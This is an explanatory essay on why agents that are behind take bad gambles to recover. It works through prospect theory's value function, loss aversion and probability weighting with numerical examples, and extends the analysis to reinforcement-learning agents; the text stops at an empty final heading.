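# Gambling for Resurrection: Why Agents That Are Behind Take Desperate Risks

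## What gambling for resurrection is, and the theory behind it

Gambling for resurrection means taking a gamble that is bad on average because it offers a chance of escaping a loss or failure. Suppose a trader has lost $1 million on a position that is still open. She can close it and accept the loss, or she can double it. If she doubles it, a rebound of half the earlier fall would bring her back to zero, while a further fall as large as that rebound would leave her $2 million down. If the rebound has a 48% chance and the further fall 52%, doubling loses her another $40,000 on average. She doubles anyway because no other move can bring her back to zero today.

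A bet is a gamble for resurrection only if the agent is behind and the bet is bad on average. A trader who doubles her position because she has good grounds to expect a rise is making an ordinary investment, even if she is behind. "Bad on average" has to count everyone's gains and losses together, because the term is commonly used where someone else bears losses, and the bet may then be sensible for the person making it. Economists apply the term to insolvent banks that regulators have left open, whose owners keep the winnings from a risky loan while the deposit insurer covers most of the losses. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) apply it to a leader who continues a failing war that well-informed citizens would end, because the leader would lose office by stopping.

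### Prospect theory

The usual psychological explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed as an alternative to expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each level of wealth she might end up with, multiplies each utility by its probability and adds up the results. Economists normally assume that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009) points out that under this assumption a person turns down every bet that loses money on average, which makes the trader's decision to double hard to explain.

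In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave students and university faculty hypothetical choices involving sums in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. They told one group to imagine receiving 1,000, then choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the sure 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% gambled. In terms of final wealth, both problems offer the same choice between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The respondents evidently ignored the initial gift and considered only the gain or loss that followed.

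The first element of prospect theory is the reference point, the level of outcome from which a person counts gains and losses. Outcomes below it make up the loss domain. In expected utility theory, a person with $100,000 has the same utility whether she started with $95,000 or $105,000. In prospect theory, she has gained in the first case and lost in the second, so she may choose differently in each.

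Kahneman and Tversky found that people treat risk differently when they face losses instead of gains. Offered 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of respondents took the sure gain. When the gains were turned into losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. That gamble loses 3,200 on average, so these respondents accepted an extra expected loss of 200 for a one-in-five chance of losing nothing. People who gamble for resurrection make the same kind of trade.

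The theory accounts for such choices partly through the value function, a curve that turns each gain or loss into subjective value. The curve bends because of diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. For example, the difference between losing 100 and losing 200 feels larger than the difference between losing 1,100 and losing 1,200. This makes the curve concave for gains and convex for losses. A concave curve rises above a straight line drawn between its ends, like an arched bridge, and a convex curve sags below that line, like a chain hanging between two posts. The two pieces meet at the reference point and form a leaning S.

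The preference for a probable loss of 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000 does not by itself establish the convex part, because people may especially dislike losses that are certain. Kahneman and Tversky therefore also offered a choice between two uncertain options: a 25% chance of losing 6,000, or a 25% chance of losing 4,000 together with a separate 25% chance of losing 2,000. The average loss is 1,500 either way, and since every possible loss has the same probability, any distortion of probabilities cancels out. Of 64 respondents, 70% chose to risk the single large loss, which is consistent with losing 6,000 feeling less bad than the pain of losing 4,000 plus the pain of losing 2,000.

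Loss aversion, a separate property, means that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. It makes the curve steeper just below the reference point than just above it, and it explains why most people refuse an even bet to win or lose the same amount.

In a later version of the theory Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value function an explicit form:

v(x) = x^a, for gains (x ≥ 0)

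v(x) = −L(−x)^a, for losses (x < 0)

Here x is the gain or loss relative to the reference point. The exponent a sets the curvature. Both halves of the curve are straight at a = 1 and bend more as a falls. L sets the strength of loss aversion. To estimate a and L, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and series of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were a = 0.88, for both gains and losses, and L = 2.25.

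With these numbers, a gain of 100 has a value of about 57.5 and a loss of 100 a value of about −129.5. Increasing a loss from 100 to 200 lowers the value by another 108.8, while increasing it from 1,000 to 1,100 lowers it by only 85.9. Losses therefore weigh much more than equal gains, but the value function curves fairly gently over losses. Since this curvature is what favours gambling when behind, its gentleness is a reason not to expect the value function alone to make people accept terrible odds.

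This evidence has two limits. The first experiments used imaginary money, which Kahneman and Tversky conceded was a weakness, and the students in 1992 received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman reported that paying people according to their results had made little difference in comparable experiments, though they granted that the stakes in such experiments are usually small compared with people's incomes. Kahneman and Tversky also described the curve as only "commonly" convex for losses. A person's aversion may rise sharply near a loss that would force her to sell her house, and the curve can turn concave around that point. The convex curve is least certain for losses that large, which matter most for catastrophic gambles.

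The remaining element is probability weighting. In prospect theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The weight is usually higher than the probability when the probability is small, and lower when it is moderate or large. In the 1979 experiments, 72% of respondents preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, and 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. As Barberis stresses, a person who prefers the lottery ticket may know that her chance is one in a thousand; the weight describes how much that chance counts in her decision.

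### Long shots and rare-catastrophe gambles

An agent that is behind can face two kinds of dangerous gamble. A long shot offers a small chance of recovery and a large chance of ending worse off. A rare-catastrophe gamble will probably bring recovery but carries a small chance of a very large loss.

Suppose an agent is down 100 and can take one of two gambles. The first is a long shot, with a 5% chance of getting back to zero and a 95% chance of ending 110 down. The second risks a rare catastrophe, with a 99% chance of getting back to zero and a 1% chance of ending 10,450 down. Both leave the agent 104.5 down on average, which is 4.5 worse than not gambling. But an agent that overweights small probabilities will treat them differently, because the unlikely outcome is recovery in the first gamble and disaster in the second.

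The two gambles also look very different to an observer. If a hundred agents take the long shot, about 95 will end up worse off, and the observer will soon notice that something is wrong. If a hundred take the rare-catastrophe gamble, about 99 will recover completely, so their choice will look like good judgment and the observer may well reward it.

The trader's single doubling is close to an even bet and belongs to neither type, but repeated doubling becomes a rare-catastrophe gamble. Suppose she doubles again after each further fall, at the same odds, and stops once she is back to zero or has lost seven times in a row. Her chance of recovering is now about 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases she has lost $128 million, and her average loss has grown from $1 million to about $1.32 million. Barberis finds a milder version of this in his model of a casino that offers only fair bets of a fixed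 size. The gambler typically enters planning to stop if he starts losing, but once he is playing he wants to continue while he is behind and leave when he is well ahead. His possible results therefore have a long tail on the side of losses. A gambler who foresaw this would almost always stay out of the casino.

### Learning agents

An artificial agent can face the same choices, which can be described using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. A learning agent is a program that acts, observes the result and adjusts how it acts in future. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, often by giving each available action a probability. After an action, the agent receives a reward, a number that its designers have tied to the outcome, such as the profit on a trade. The return is the sum of the rewards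 over an episode, such as one game or one trading day, although designers often give later rewards less weight. Training normally changes the policy to increase the average return.

An agent of this kind has no built-in preference for risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, call an agent risk neutral if it ignores how widely the possible outcomes spread, risk averse if it will give up some average payoff for more certainty, and risk prone if it prefers the wider spread. A policy that maximizes the average return is risk neutral towards the return. In the trader's place, with dollars of profit as the reward, such a policy closes the position, because doubling loses $40,000 on average. If the designers instead set the reward to 1 when the day ends at zero or better and 0 otherwise, closing now yields 0 for certain and doubling yields 0.48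 on average. The policy is still risk neutral towards the return, but it now doubles because the reward has changed.

### Where the taste for risk comes from, and where "behind" begins

In any case of gambling for resurrection, the agent might gamble because it likes risk in the loss domain or because something else rewards the risk, and its behaviour alone may not show which. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models leaders in international conflicts who care only about staying in office. When the outcome is poor, each small improvement raises a leader's chance of staying in office by more than the last; once the leader is fairly safe, further improvements add less and less. The leader's utility, plotted against the outcome, is again S-shaped and convex at the bad end, although the model assumes no psychological liking for risk. Someone who saw only the leader's choices could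 easily attribute them to the liking for risk that prospect theory describes.

Sharma (2022), in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, found that many American savings and loans, a type of mortgage lender, cut back their risk-taking after the government stopped assisting failed institutions in 1989. A liking for risk in losses would not by itself explain this change, since ending assistance did not reduce the industry's losses. Whether risk-taking comes from preferences or incentives also affects how to discourage it. Kahneman and Tversky thought that stating a decision in terms of final wealth was perhaps the most effective way to stop people from seeking risk in losses. That might help a trader who cannot bear to book a loss, but it would do little to deter a bank owner whose losses fall on an insurer, because he stands to gain from the gamble however he describes it.

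Whether a person gambles also depends on the reference point from which he measures gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky usually took this to be his current position, but they allowed that it could also be an expectation, an aspiration, or an earlier position he has not yet given up. They imagined someone who has already lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now choose between a sure 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. If he has come to terms with the loss, he sees a choice between gains. If he has not, he sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, and he is more likely to gamble.

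The trader's choice can depend on where she starts counting gains and losses, even when her position, the odds and her character stay the same. The 1992 estimates can be used to show this, with amounts measured in millions of dollars and probability weighting left out. If she counts from where she stood before the loss, closing the position has a value of −2.25 and doubling it has a value of about −2.15, so she doubles. If she counts from where she stands now, closing has a value of 0 and doubling is a bet to win or lose $1 million at slightly unfavourable odds, with a value of −0.69, so she closes.

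## Why a curved value function favours gambles below the reference point

The curve in the value function led the trader to double her position when she measured outcomes from where she stood before the loss. Suppose an agent is 100 behind its reference point and can either stay there or accept an even chance of getting back to zero or falling to 200 behind. Either way, it ends 100 behind on average. With the 1992 estimates (a = 0.88, L = 2.25), the first 100 of loss lowers value by 129.5 units, and the second 100 lowers it by only 108.8. A half chance of removing the first 100 adds 64.7 units on average, while a half chance of adding the second subtracts 54.4, so gambling leaves the agent 10.3 units better off on average.

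The same reasoning applies to every fair gamble whose outcomes all lie in the loss domain, as long as the agent weighs outcomes by their true probabilities. If we draw a straight line between the two possible outcomes on the value function, the gamble's value is the height of that line at the average outcome. The value of taking the average loss for certain is the height of the curve at the same point. The curve is convex, so it lies below the line, and the sure loss is worse than the gamble. The agent will therefore also accept odds somewhat worse than fair, and the size of the gap between line and curve determines how much worse.

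### How bad a gamble the agent accepts

Suppose the agent is D behind. A gamble brings it back to zero with probability p and otherwise leaves it k times as far behind as it was. Staying put has a value of −L × D^a, and gambling has a value of −(1 − p) × L × (kD)^a. Dividing both by L × D^a shows that the agent gambles when

p > 1 − k^(−a)

A fair gamble has p = 1 − 1/k. The table shows the formula's results for three gambles available to an agent that is 100 behind, first with the 1992 exponent and then with a much more curved function.

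| Gamble | Fair chance of recovery | Lowest chance accepted, a = 0.88 | Lowest chance accepted, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover 100 or lose 100 more | 50% | 45.7% | 29.3% |
| Recover 100 or lose 900 more | 90% | 86.8% | 68.4% |
| Recover 100 or lose 10 more | 9.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

At a = 0.88 the agent accepts odds only a few percentage points worse than fair, which few people would call desperate. For example, it would turn down a 45% chance of recovering 100 against a 55% chance of losing another 100. At a = 0.5 it would accept some gambles with less than a one-in-three chance of recovery.

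However, percentages understate how bad the gamble is when the possible loss is large. At the lowest chance of success it will accept, the agent ends up on average k^(1−a) times as far behind as if it had stayed put. Even with a gentle curve (a = 0.88), an agent that is 100 behind and risks losing 900 more will accept an average result of 132 behind. If the bad outcome were a thousand times the present loss, it would accept an average of about 229 behind.

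This matters for the choice between the earlier long shot, which has a 5% chance of recovery, and the rare-catastrophe gamble, which has a 99% chance. The two gambles are equally bad on average. With a = 0.88, the agent refuses the long shot because it would need an 8% chance of recovery, but accepts the rare-catastrophe gamble because it needs only a 98.3% chance. The catastrophe would leave the agent 10,450 down, which is 104.5 times the present loss but only about 60 times as bad in value, because the curve flattens as losses grow. Overweighting small probabilities can reverse both choices.

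### What loss aversion does

L dropped out of the formula because no outcome lay above the reference point. L multiplies the values of the sure loss and the gamble equally, and an outcome of zero has a value of zero whatever L is. In this model, a strongly loss-averse agent therefore accepts exactly the same odds of getting back to zero as an agent with no loss aversion, though one might expect people who hate losses most to gamble hardest to escape them.

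The loss-aversion coefficient L begins to matter when a win would carry the agent past zero. Consider an agent that is 100 behind and can choose between a 50% chance of recovering 100 and a 25% chance of winning 200, with no further loss possible in either case. Both add 50 on average. With L = 2.25, the first has a value of −64.7 and the second −82.7, so the agent prefers the chance to break even. Without loss aversion, the two would have the same value. The agent's preference arises because loss aversion makes recovering the 100 count for more than winning another 100 beyond zero.

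The effect also appears when the agent faces the same bet, to win or lose 100, from different starting points. At the reference point, it requires a 69% chance of winning. If it is 50 behind, it requires 53%, and if it is 100 behind, it accepts 46%. The required chance then rises again, to 48% at 200 behind and 49.7% at 1,000 behind, because the curve is nearly straight across a range of 200 that deep in losses. The agent is most willing to bet when a win would bring it exactly back to the reference point. When it is deep in losses, small bets hold little extra appeal, and only larger ones produce the same effect.

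Most of the drop from 69% to 46% happens because loss aversion no longer deters the agent. Without loss aversion, it would have demanded 50% at the reference point, so curvature accounts for only the last four points. Someone who refuses even bets while level and takes them while behind has therefore mainly lost a reason to avoid risk, though he may seem to have acquired a strong taste for it.

### How curved the function is over losses

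These thresholds depend on a, which is hard to measure because a person can seek risk over losses without having a convex value function. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, describe someone who finds a sure loss of €40 as bad as a 50% chance of losing €100. If he gives that chance a weight below 0.4, his value function could be concave.

The problem affects Kahneman and Tversky's finding that most people prefer an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. A value function with a = 0.88 and unweighted probabilities predicts that people will choose the sure loss. Curvature alone produces the majority choice only if a is below about 0.78. Either the curve bends more than the 1992 estimate implies, or respondents gave the 80% chance a weight of less than 0.8.

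Abdellaoui and his co-authors ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. They first found the probability that each of 48 French economics students treated as a half when facing losses; the median was 59%. They then asked each student what sure loss was as bad as a larger loss at that probability, which meant the sure loss was half as bad as the larger one. Repeating this step let them trace the curve without assuming a formula for it. They classified the curve over losses as convex for 33 students, concave for 4 and mixed for 11. The median exponent was 0.725, which makes losing about 38,000 francs half as bad as losing 100,000. If they had ignored probability weighting, they would have estimated an exponent of 0.567 and greatly overstated the curvature.

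The largest loss in that experiment was more than a year of the students' income, so convexity can extend to severe losses. But the losses were hypothetical, and Abdellaoui and colleagues note that real stakes tend to reduce risk seeking. Earlier studies that allowed for probability weighting had also found less curvature, with median exponents between 0.84 and 0.97. Convexity was the most common individual pattern in those studies, but only 24% to 47% of subjects showed it, and many others had straight or concave curves. A person with a straight curve would be indifferent to a fair gamble for recovery, and one with a concave curve would refuse it.

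A much larger body of evidence points to a stronger average bend. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 subjects in 69 countries. Its average for losses corresponds to an exponent of about 0.71. About 24% of the loss estimates implied a concave curve, but many estimates were pooled over whole groups, so we can't infer from this how many individuals have concave curves.

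With a = 0.71, the agent that is 100 behind needs at least a 39% chance of recovering the 100 to risk losing another 100. It needs about 80% to risk losing 900 more, and 6.5% to risk losing 10 more. It still refuses the 5% long shot. But when it risks losing 900 more, it now accepts ending 195 behind on average, nearly double its present loss. "Mild" fairly describes the 1992 curve, and the newer average when the possible further loss is modest. It describes the newer average much less well when a gamble carries a small chance of a loss many times larger than the one the agent wants to escape.

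Neither number should be treated as a constant of human nature. Imai and colleagues found that the way a study asked people to choose predicted its curvature estimate better than any other feature of the study. Experiments that had people compare a gamble with a list of sure amounts gave estimates 0.25 lower than experiments that offered one pair of options at a time. That difference is nearly as large as the average curvature over losses, which is 0.29 on a scale where zero is a straight line. Tversky and Kahneman had people compare gambles with series of sure amounts in 1992, which may partly explain their gentle curve. Even after accounting for the studies' recorded features, the meta-analysis left about half the variation between them unexplained.

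### The dispute over loss aversion

Researchers have argued more about loss aversion than about curvature. That dispute doesn't matter for an agent trying to get back to zero, because L cancels, but loss aversion does affect how reluctant people are to start gambling and whether they stop once they are even.

Much of the criticism concerns when losses weigh more than gains. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, describe a review by Yechiam and Hochman of 24 studies that offered equal chances of winning or losing the same amount. Only 4 found loss-averse choices. They also describe experiments by Walasek and Stewart in which loss aversion appeared when possible gains ran up to $40 and possible losses up to $20, but not when the two ranges were equal. If people judge an amount partly by comparing it with the others on offer, a $20 loss may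 seem large simply because it is the worst in the experiment.

Yechiam (2018) argues that losses may weigh more than gains only beyond certain cut-off points, where they bring further harm such as a risk of economic ruin. Students in one study he cites gave great weight to a drop in salary that would have left them unable to pay their rent. This kind of loss aversion would depend on a person's circumstances and might disappear for small bets.

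The main quantitative reply is *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average L of 1.955 (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102). Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this average with the slightly higher 1992 figure of 2.25 and the much lower 1.31 that Walasek, Mullett and Stewart obtained from 17 studies of financial lotteries. An agent at its reference point would demand a 66% chance of winning an even-stakes bet if L is 1.955, and a 57% chance if L is 1.31. Once it is behind by the amount of the bet, it accepts a 46% chance in both cases, given a = 0.88.

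The large average does not show whether people are loss averse when the stakes are small. Mrkva and colleagues replied to the critics in 2020 that loss aversion is real but varies with people and circumstances. Zeif and Yechiam later reproduced Mrkva's result with the original method, as listed in FORRT's replication atlas entry *Moderating Loss Aversion*. They then ran five studies with 2,001 participants that presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts. The critics' case is therefore strongest for small bets and weaker for the large losses that matter in catastrophic gambles. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins (2019) similarly concludes that the effect typically appears when the stakes are material and turning down the bet is not the default.

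A group with an average L near 2 can still include many people who are gain-seeking, meaning that they give gains more weight than equal losses. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes to gains and losses in two experiments with 1,524 subjects in total. About three quarters were loss-averse, and about one quarter were gain-seeking. The paper also cites work by Chapman and colleagues that found up to 59% gain-seeking behaviour in the general population, well above the level in student samples.

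A gain-seeking agent has no special reason to stop at zero. If L is 0.5, an agent that is 50 behind will accept a bet to win or lose 100 if the chance of winning is at least 35%, while the standard loss-averse agent needs at least 53%.

How people feel about their present position may help explain who seeks gains. In *Reference-Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) propose that someone choosing between a sure option and a gamble compares both possible results of the gamble with the sure option. They draw on earlier experiments in which people imagined expecting a particular exam grade and then getting a better or worse one. Those who felt good about the expected grade reacted more strongly to the worse one, while those who felt bad about it reacted more strongly to the better one. Mellers and Yin also report three further studies of risky choices, in which people who disliked the sure option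 were often gain-seeking.

Mellers and Yin's account and prospect theory can predict the same choice for someone who is behind. With a convex value function, an agent that is 100 behind gains more value from recovering 100 than it loses by falling another 100, so it looks gain-seeking when measured from its present position. The accounts differ for a person who is behind but content with where he stands. Prospect theory predicts that he will gamble if his reference point is still the higher level, while Mellers and Yin expect him to be cautious.

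## Small probabilities: which catastrophic gambles are taken and which refused

When it weighed outcomes by their true probabilities, the agent that is 100 behind refused the 5% long shot and accepted the gamble with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Both choices depend on an unlikely outcome, and people do not usually treat small chances in proportion to their size. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman described how people treat them with the formula

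w(p) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d)

Here p is the probability of the loss and w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision. If d = 1, the weight equals the probability, and as d falls the weight differs more from the probability. The median estimate of d was 0.69 for losses, and 0.61 in the matching formula for gains. With d = 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 4.0% and a 5% chance gets 11.1%. Larger chances get less weight than their probability, with 45.4% for an even chance and 85.0% for a 95% chance.

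Tversky and Kahneman explain this shape by diminishing sensitivity, the same principle that curves the value function. People judge a probability by its distance from impossibility and from certainty, so a change matters most near either end. Lowering the chance of a loss from 50% to 45% removes only 3 points of weight, while lowering it from 5% to zero removes 11 and lowering it from 100% to 95% removes 15. People will therefore give up a lot for a slim chance of escaping a certain loss, or to eliminate a slim chance of disaster.

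### The fourfold pattern

These weights, combined with the value function, produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) illustrates it with median answers from the 1992 experiment. Each cell of the table gives the sure amount that people found equivalent to the gamble.

| | Gain of $100 | Loss of $100 |
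|---|---|---|
| 5% chance | $14 (risk seeking) | $8 (risk averse) |
| 95% chance | $78 (risk averse) | $84 (risk seeking) |

A 5% chance of losing $100 costs $5 on average, but people would pay up to $8 to avoid it, much as they buy insurance. A 95% chance of losing $100 costs $95 on average, yet they would pay no more than $84 to avoid it. Gambling for resurrection usually refers to the second kind of choice, in which a person who is nearly certain to lose gambles on the 5% chance of losing nothing.

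The value function alone cannot produce this pattern. If people just had a convex curve over losses, they would seek risk when the chance of loss was 5% as well as when it was 95%. Tversky and Wakker add that the pattern appears over a wide range of payoffs, so a curve that bends one way for small sums and the other way for large ones does not explain it either. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020) offer one rival explanation in *Salience and Skewness Preferences*. They argue that unlikely but outstanding payoffs attract attention, which would also lead people to seek small chances of a large gain and avoid small chances of a large loss.

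In the 1992 experiment, 22 of the 25 students showed the full pattern. The other three mostly took risks even when the chance of a loss was 10% or less, so they lacked the caution that would protect against a rare catastrophe.

People still seem to like long shots when the stakes are large and real. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata with master's students in Beijing. Those in the best-paid condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session, and on average they valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they could only win money, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people treat a small chance of a ruinous loss.

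### Two gambles for an agent that is behind

An agent that is 100 behind is offered a 99% chance of full recovery and a 1% chance of ending 10,000 behind. The gamble is fair, since it leaves the agent 100 behind on average. With a = 0.88 and no weighting, the gamble has a value of −74.5 and staying put has a value of −129.5, so the agent accepts. If the agent gives the 1% chance a weight of 4.0%, the value of the gamble falls to −296, the same as a sure loss of about 255, and the agent refuses.

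The agent refuses this gamble by a wide margin. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, it would accept only if the catastrophe left it no more than about 3,900 behind, for an average result of 39 behind. It therefore turns down some gambles that would cut its average loss by more than half. If the catastrophe still leaves it 10,000 behind, the agent accepts only when the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.3%.

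Suppose the agent can risk a further loss for a 5% chance of full recovery. A fair gamble would put another 5.3 at risk. Curvature alone makes the agent willing to risk 6.0. With weighting, it will risk 20.3, because a 95% chance of the bad outcome counts as only 85%. With weighting but a straight value function, it would still risk 17.7, so almost all of its willingness to take this gamble comes from weighting.

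The raw answers from 1992 support the same conclusion without the formula. People judged a 95% chance of losing $100 to be as bad as a sure loss of $84, so a sure loss of $100 should be about as bad as a 95% chance of losing $119. The extra $19 at risk is close to the calculated 20. They judged a 1% chance of losing $200 to be as bad as a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 to be as bad as a sure loss of $14. The average losses are only $2 and $4, so people were cautious in both cases, but much more so in the second. Applying these proportions to a loss of 10,000 assumes that they hold far beyond the amounts in the experiment.

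Weighting also makes gambles with middling odds more attractive. With true probabilities, the agent needed a 45.7% chance of success to risk losing another 100 for a chance to recover 100. With weighting, it needs only 36%. Among fair gambles that bring full recovery if they succeed, the agent accepts those with more than about a one-in-four chance of failure and refuses those with less. At the 1992 estimates, weighting therefore pushes an agent in the loss domain towards gambles that usually fail and away from those that fail rarely but disastrously.

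### What happens as the catastrophe grows

This protection depends on which of two effects is stronger. As a catastrophe becomes rarer and larger while the average loss stays the same, the agent overweights its probability more. But the agent also discounts more of its size, because the value function flattens as losses grow.

Let the average loss be E, so that a catastrophe with probability p has size E/p. When p is very small, the denominator of the weighting formula is close to 1 and w(p) is roughly p^d. The disvalue of the gamble, meaning the size of its negative value, is then about

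L × p^d × (E/p)^a = L × E^a × p^(d − a)

A sure loss of E has a disvalue of L × E^a, so the gamble is about p^(d − a) times as bad as the sure loss. If a is greater than d, this ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero. If a is less than d, it shrinks to zero. If a equals d, the gamble ends up exactly as bad as the sure loss.

The next table applies the full weighting formula to four fair gambles for the agent that is 100 behind. Each number is the gamble's disvalue divided by the disvalue of staying put, so the agent accepts a gamble when its number is below 1.

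| Chance and size of catastrophe | a = 0.88, no weighting | a = 0.88, d = 0.69 | a = 0.71, d = 0.69 | a = 0.5, d = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending 1,000 behind | 0.76 | 1.29 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 1% chance of ending 10,000 behind | 0.58 | 2.28 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% chance of ending 100,000 behind | 0.44 | 3.67 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| One-in-a-million chance of ending 100 million behind | 0.19 | 13.8 | 1.32 | 0.07 |

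With the 1992 estimates, the agent's aversion grows by about 77% from the first row to the second, by about 61% from the second to the third, and then by about 55% each time the catastrophe becomes ten times rarer and ten times larger. With a = 0.5, the aversion shrinks at every step, so the agent is most willing to gamble when the possible disaster is greatest. With a = 0.71, close to the average that Imai and colleagues found for losses, the agent accepts the 10% gamble and only narrowly refuses the 1% gamble. Its caution about rare catastrophes is then so slight that a small error in either exponent could reverse it.

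The same comparison of exponents appears in work on the St. Petersburg paradox. In the original puzzle, a lottery pays 2^n with probability 2^(−n) for every whole number n. Its average payout is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. Blavatskyy's *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* uses the approximation above to show that prospect theory gives the lottery a finite value only if the exponent of the value function is below that of the weighting function. Rieger and Wang's *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2006) proves more generally, for losses as well as gains, that any gamble with a finite average has a finite subjective value if a is less than d. Of the seven studies it compares, only two report a value exponent below the weighting exponent. In both studies with separate figures for losses, the value exponent is higher, at 0.88 against 0.69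 and 0.92 against 0.70.

Below about 1%, the table describes the formula better than it describes real people, who may not have an unlimited horror of tiny risks. Tversky and Kahneman say that their formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them altogether. A person who ignores the 1% chance will see the rare-catastrophe gamble as a riskless way to recover. The formula also has implausible consequences. *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) finds that under virtually all the functional forms in use, a firm could design gambles that extract arbitrarily large average sums from its customers.

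The result would also change if the value function had a floor. Suppose nothing feels worse to the agent than bankruptcy, however large its debts. The disvalue of a catastrophe then has a maximum, so its weighted disvalue falls to zero as its probability weight does. Such an agent will accept the risk of any catastrophe that is rare enough, whatever a and d are.

Designers can choose the exponents for artificial agents. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for training an agent to maximize the prospect-theory value of its return, using a reference point, value function and probability weights that the designers supply. They also discuss a simpler objective that keeps the value function but uses true probabilities. This is equivalent to setting *d* = 1, so *a* is less than *d* for any convex power curve over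 losses. An agent trained this way would find fair gambles for recovery more attractive as the catastrophe became rarer and larger, as in the table's first column of results.

### Reaching a refused catastrophe one step at a time

Overweighting a rare catastrophe protects an agent only while the catastrophe still looks rare. The trader who lost $1 million could plan up to seven doublings, with about a 99% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of losing $128 million. If she judges the whole plan at the start, using the 1992 estimates, it is nearly three times as bad as accepting her loss, so she refuses. But if she considers only the next doubling, she sees a 48% chance of getting back to zero and a 52% chance of doubling her loss. That is only about 86% as bad as closing the position, so she doubles. If she loses again, she faces the same choice with all the amounts doubled, and she makes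 the same decision. She can therefore reach the $128 million loss by accepting one bet at a time, although she would have rejected the whole series at the start.

Barberis shows how the same inconsistency can lead someone to enter a casino in the first place. His gambler is loss-averse and would refuse a single even bet of $10, but he can make up to five such bets and decide when to stop. If he plans to leave as soon as he is no longer ahead, he has 16 chances in 32 of losing $10, 10 of breaking even, 2 of winning $10, 3 of winning $30 and 1 of winning $50. This plan makes the series of even bets resemble a lottery ticket, because it limits his loss to $10 and leaves him a small chance of a much larger win.

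With one set of parameters that Barberis uses (a = 0.95, d = 0.5, L = 1.5), the one-in-32 chance of winning $50 gets a weight of about 13%. This makes the evening attractive, though the gambler would reject the same plan if he used the true probabilities. Barberis reports similar results when the gambler wins each bet only 46% of the time. At those odds, the plan above loses $1.63 on average, but a gambler with these parameters still wants to play.

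Barberis tested 8,000 combinations of parameters with five rounds of fair bets, and the gambler entered the casino in 1,813 of them. In 1,021 of these he planned to stop early if he lost and to continue if he won. A gambler with the median 1992 estimates does not enter for five rounds, but he will if the casino offers at least 26.

Once he is losing, he abandons his plan for the same reason as the trader. A large loss looked unlikely at the start, so he gave it extra weight, but after several losing bets it is only one or two even bets away and no longer gets that weight. The convex value function then makes him prefer to keep playing. Barberis suggests this is why some gamblers take only a little cash to the casino and leave their bank cards at home.

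### Odds learned by trial

Participants in the experiments behind these weights were told the odds. An agent that has to discover the odds by trying a gamble may never see the rare outcome. If many agents each try the rare-catastrophe gamble ten times, about 90% of them will see only recoveries, and if they do the same with the 5% long shot, about 60% will see only failures. Judging by what they have seen, most will think the first gamble is safe and the second hopeless, so they will tend to take the first and refuse the second. Weighting produced the opposite choices when the agent knew the odds.

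This does not require a distorted view of probability. Across all the agents, the observed frequency of catastrophe still averages 1%. But the few who see a catastrophe in ten tries will estimate the risk at 10% or more, while the large majority will see none and estimate it at zero, so the typical agent underestimates the risk.

Training an agent on samples raises the same difficulty. Lepel and Barakat do not assume that the agent knows how its environment works, so their method estimates the weighted value from sampled runs. The estimates approach the correct value as the number of runs grows, but a small batch can easily miss a rare event. About 60% of 50-run batches will not contain a catastrophe that has a 1% chance per run, and no weighting formula can give weight to a loss that is missing from the batch. If the catastrophe appears once in a batch, its frequency there is 2%, which gets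 a weight of 6.2%. Averaged over many batches, the weight is about 2.8%, less than the 4.0% that the agent would apply if it knew the true odds.

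## How the reference point is set and how it moves

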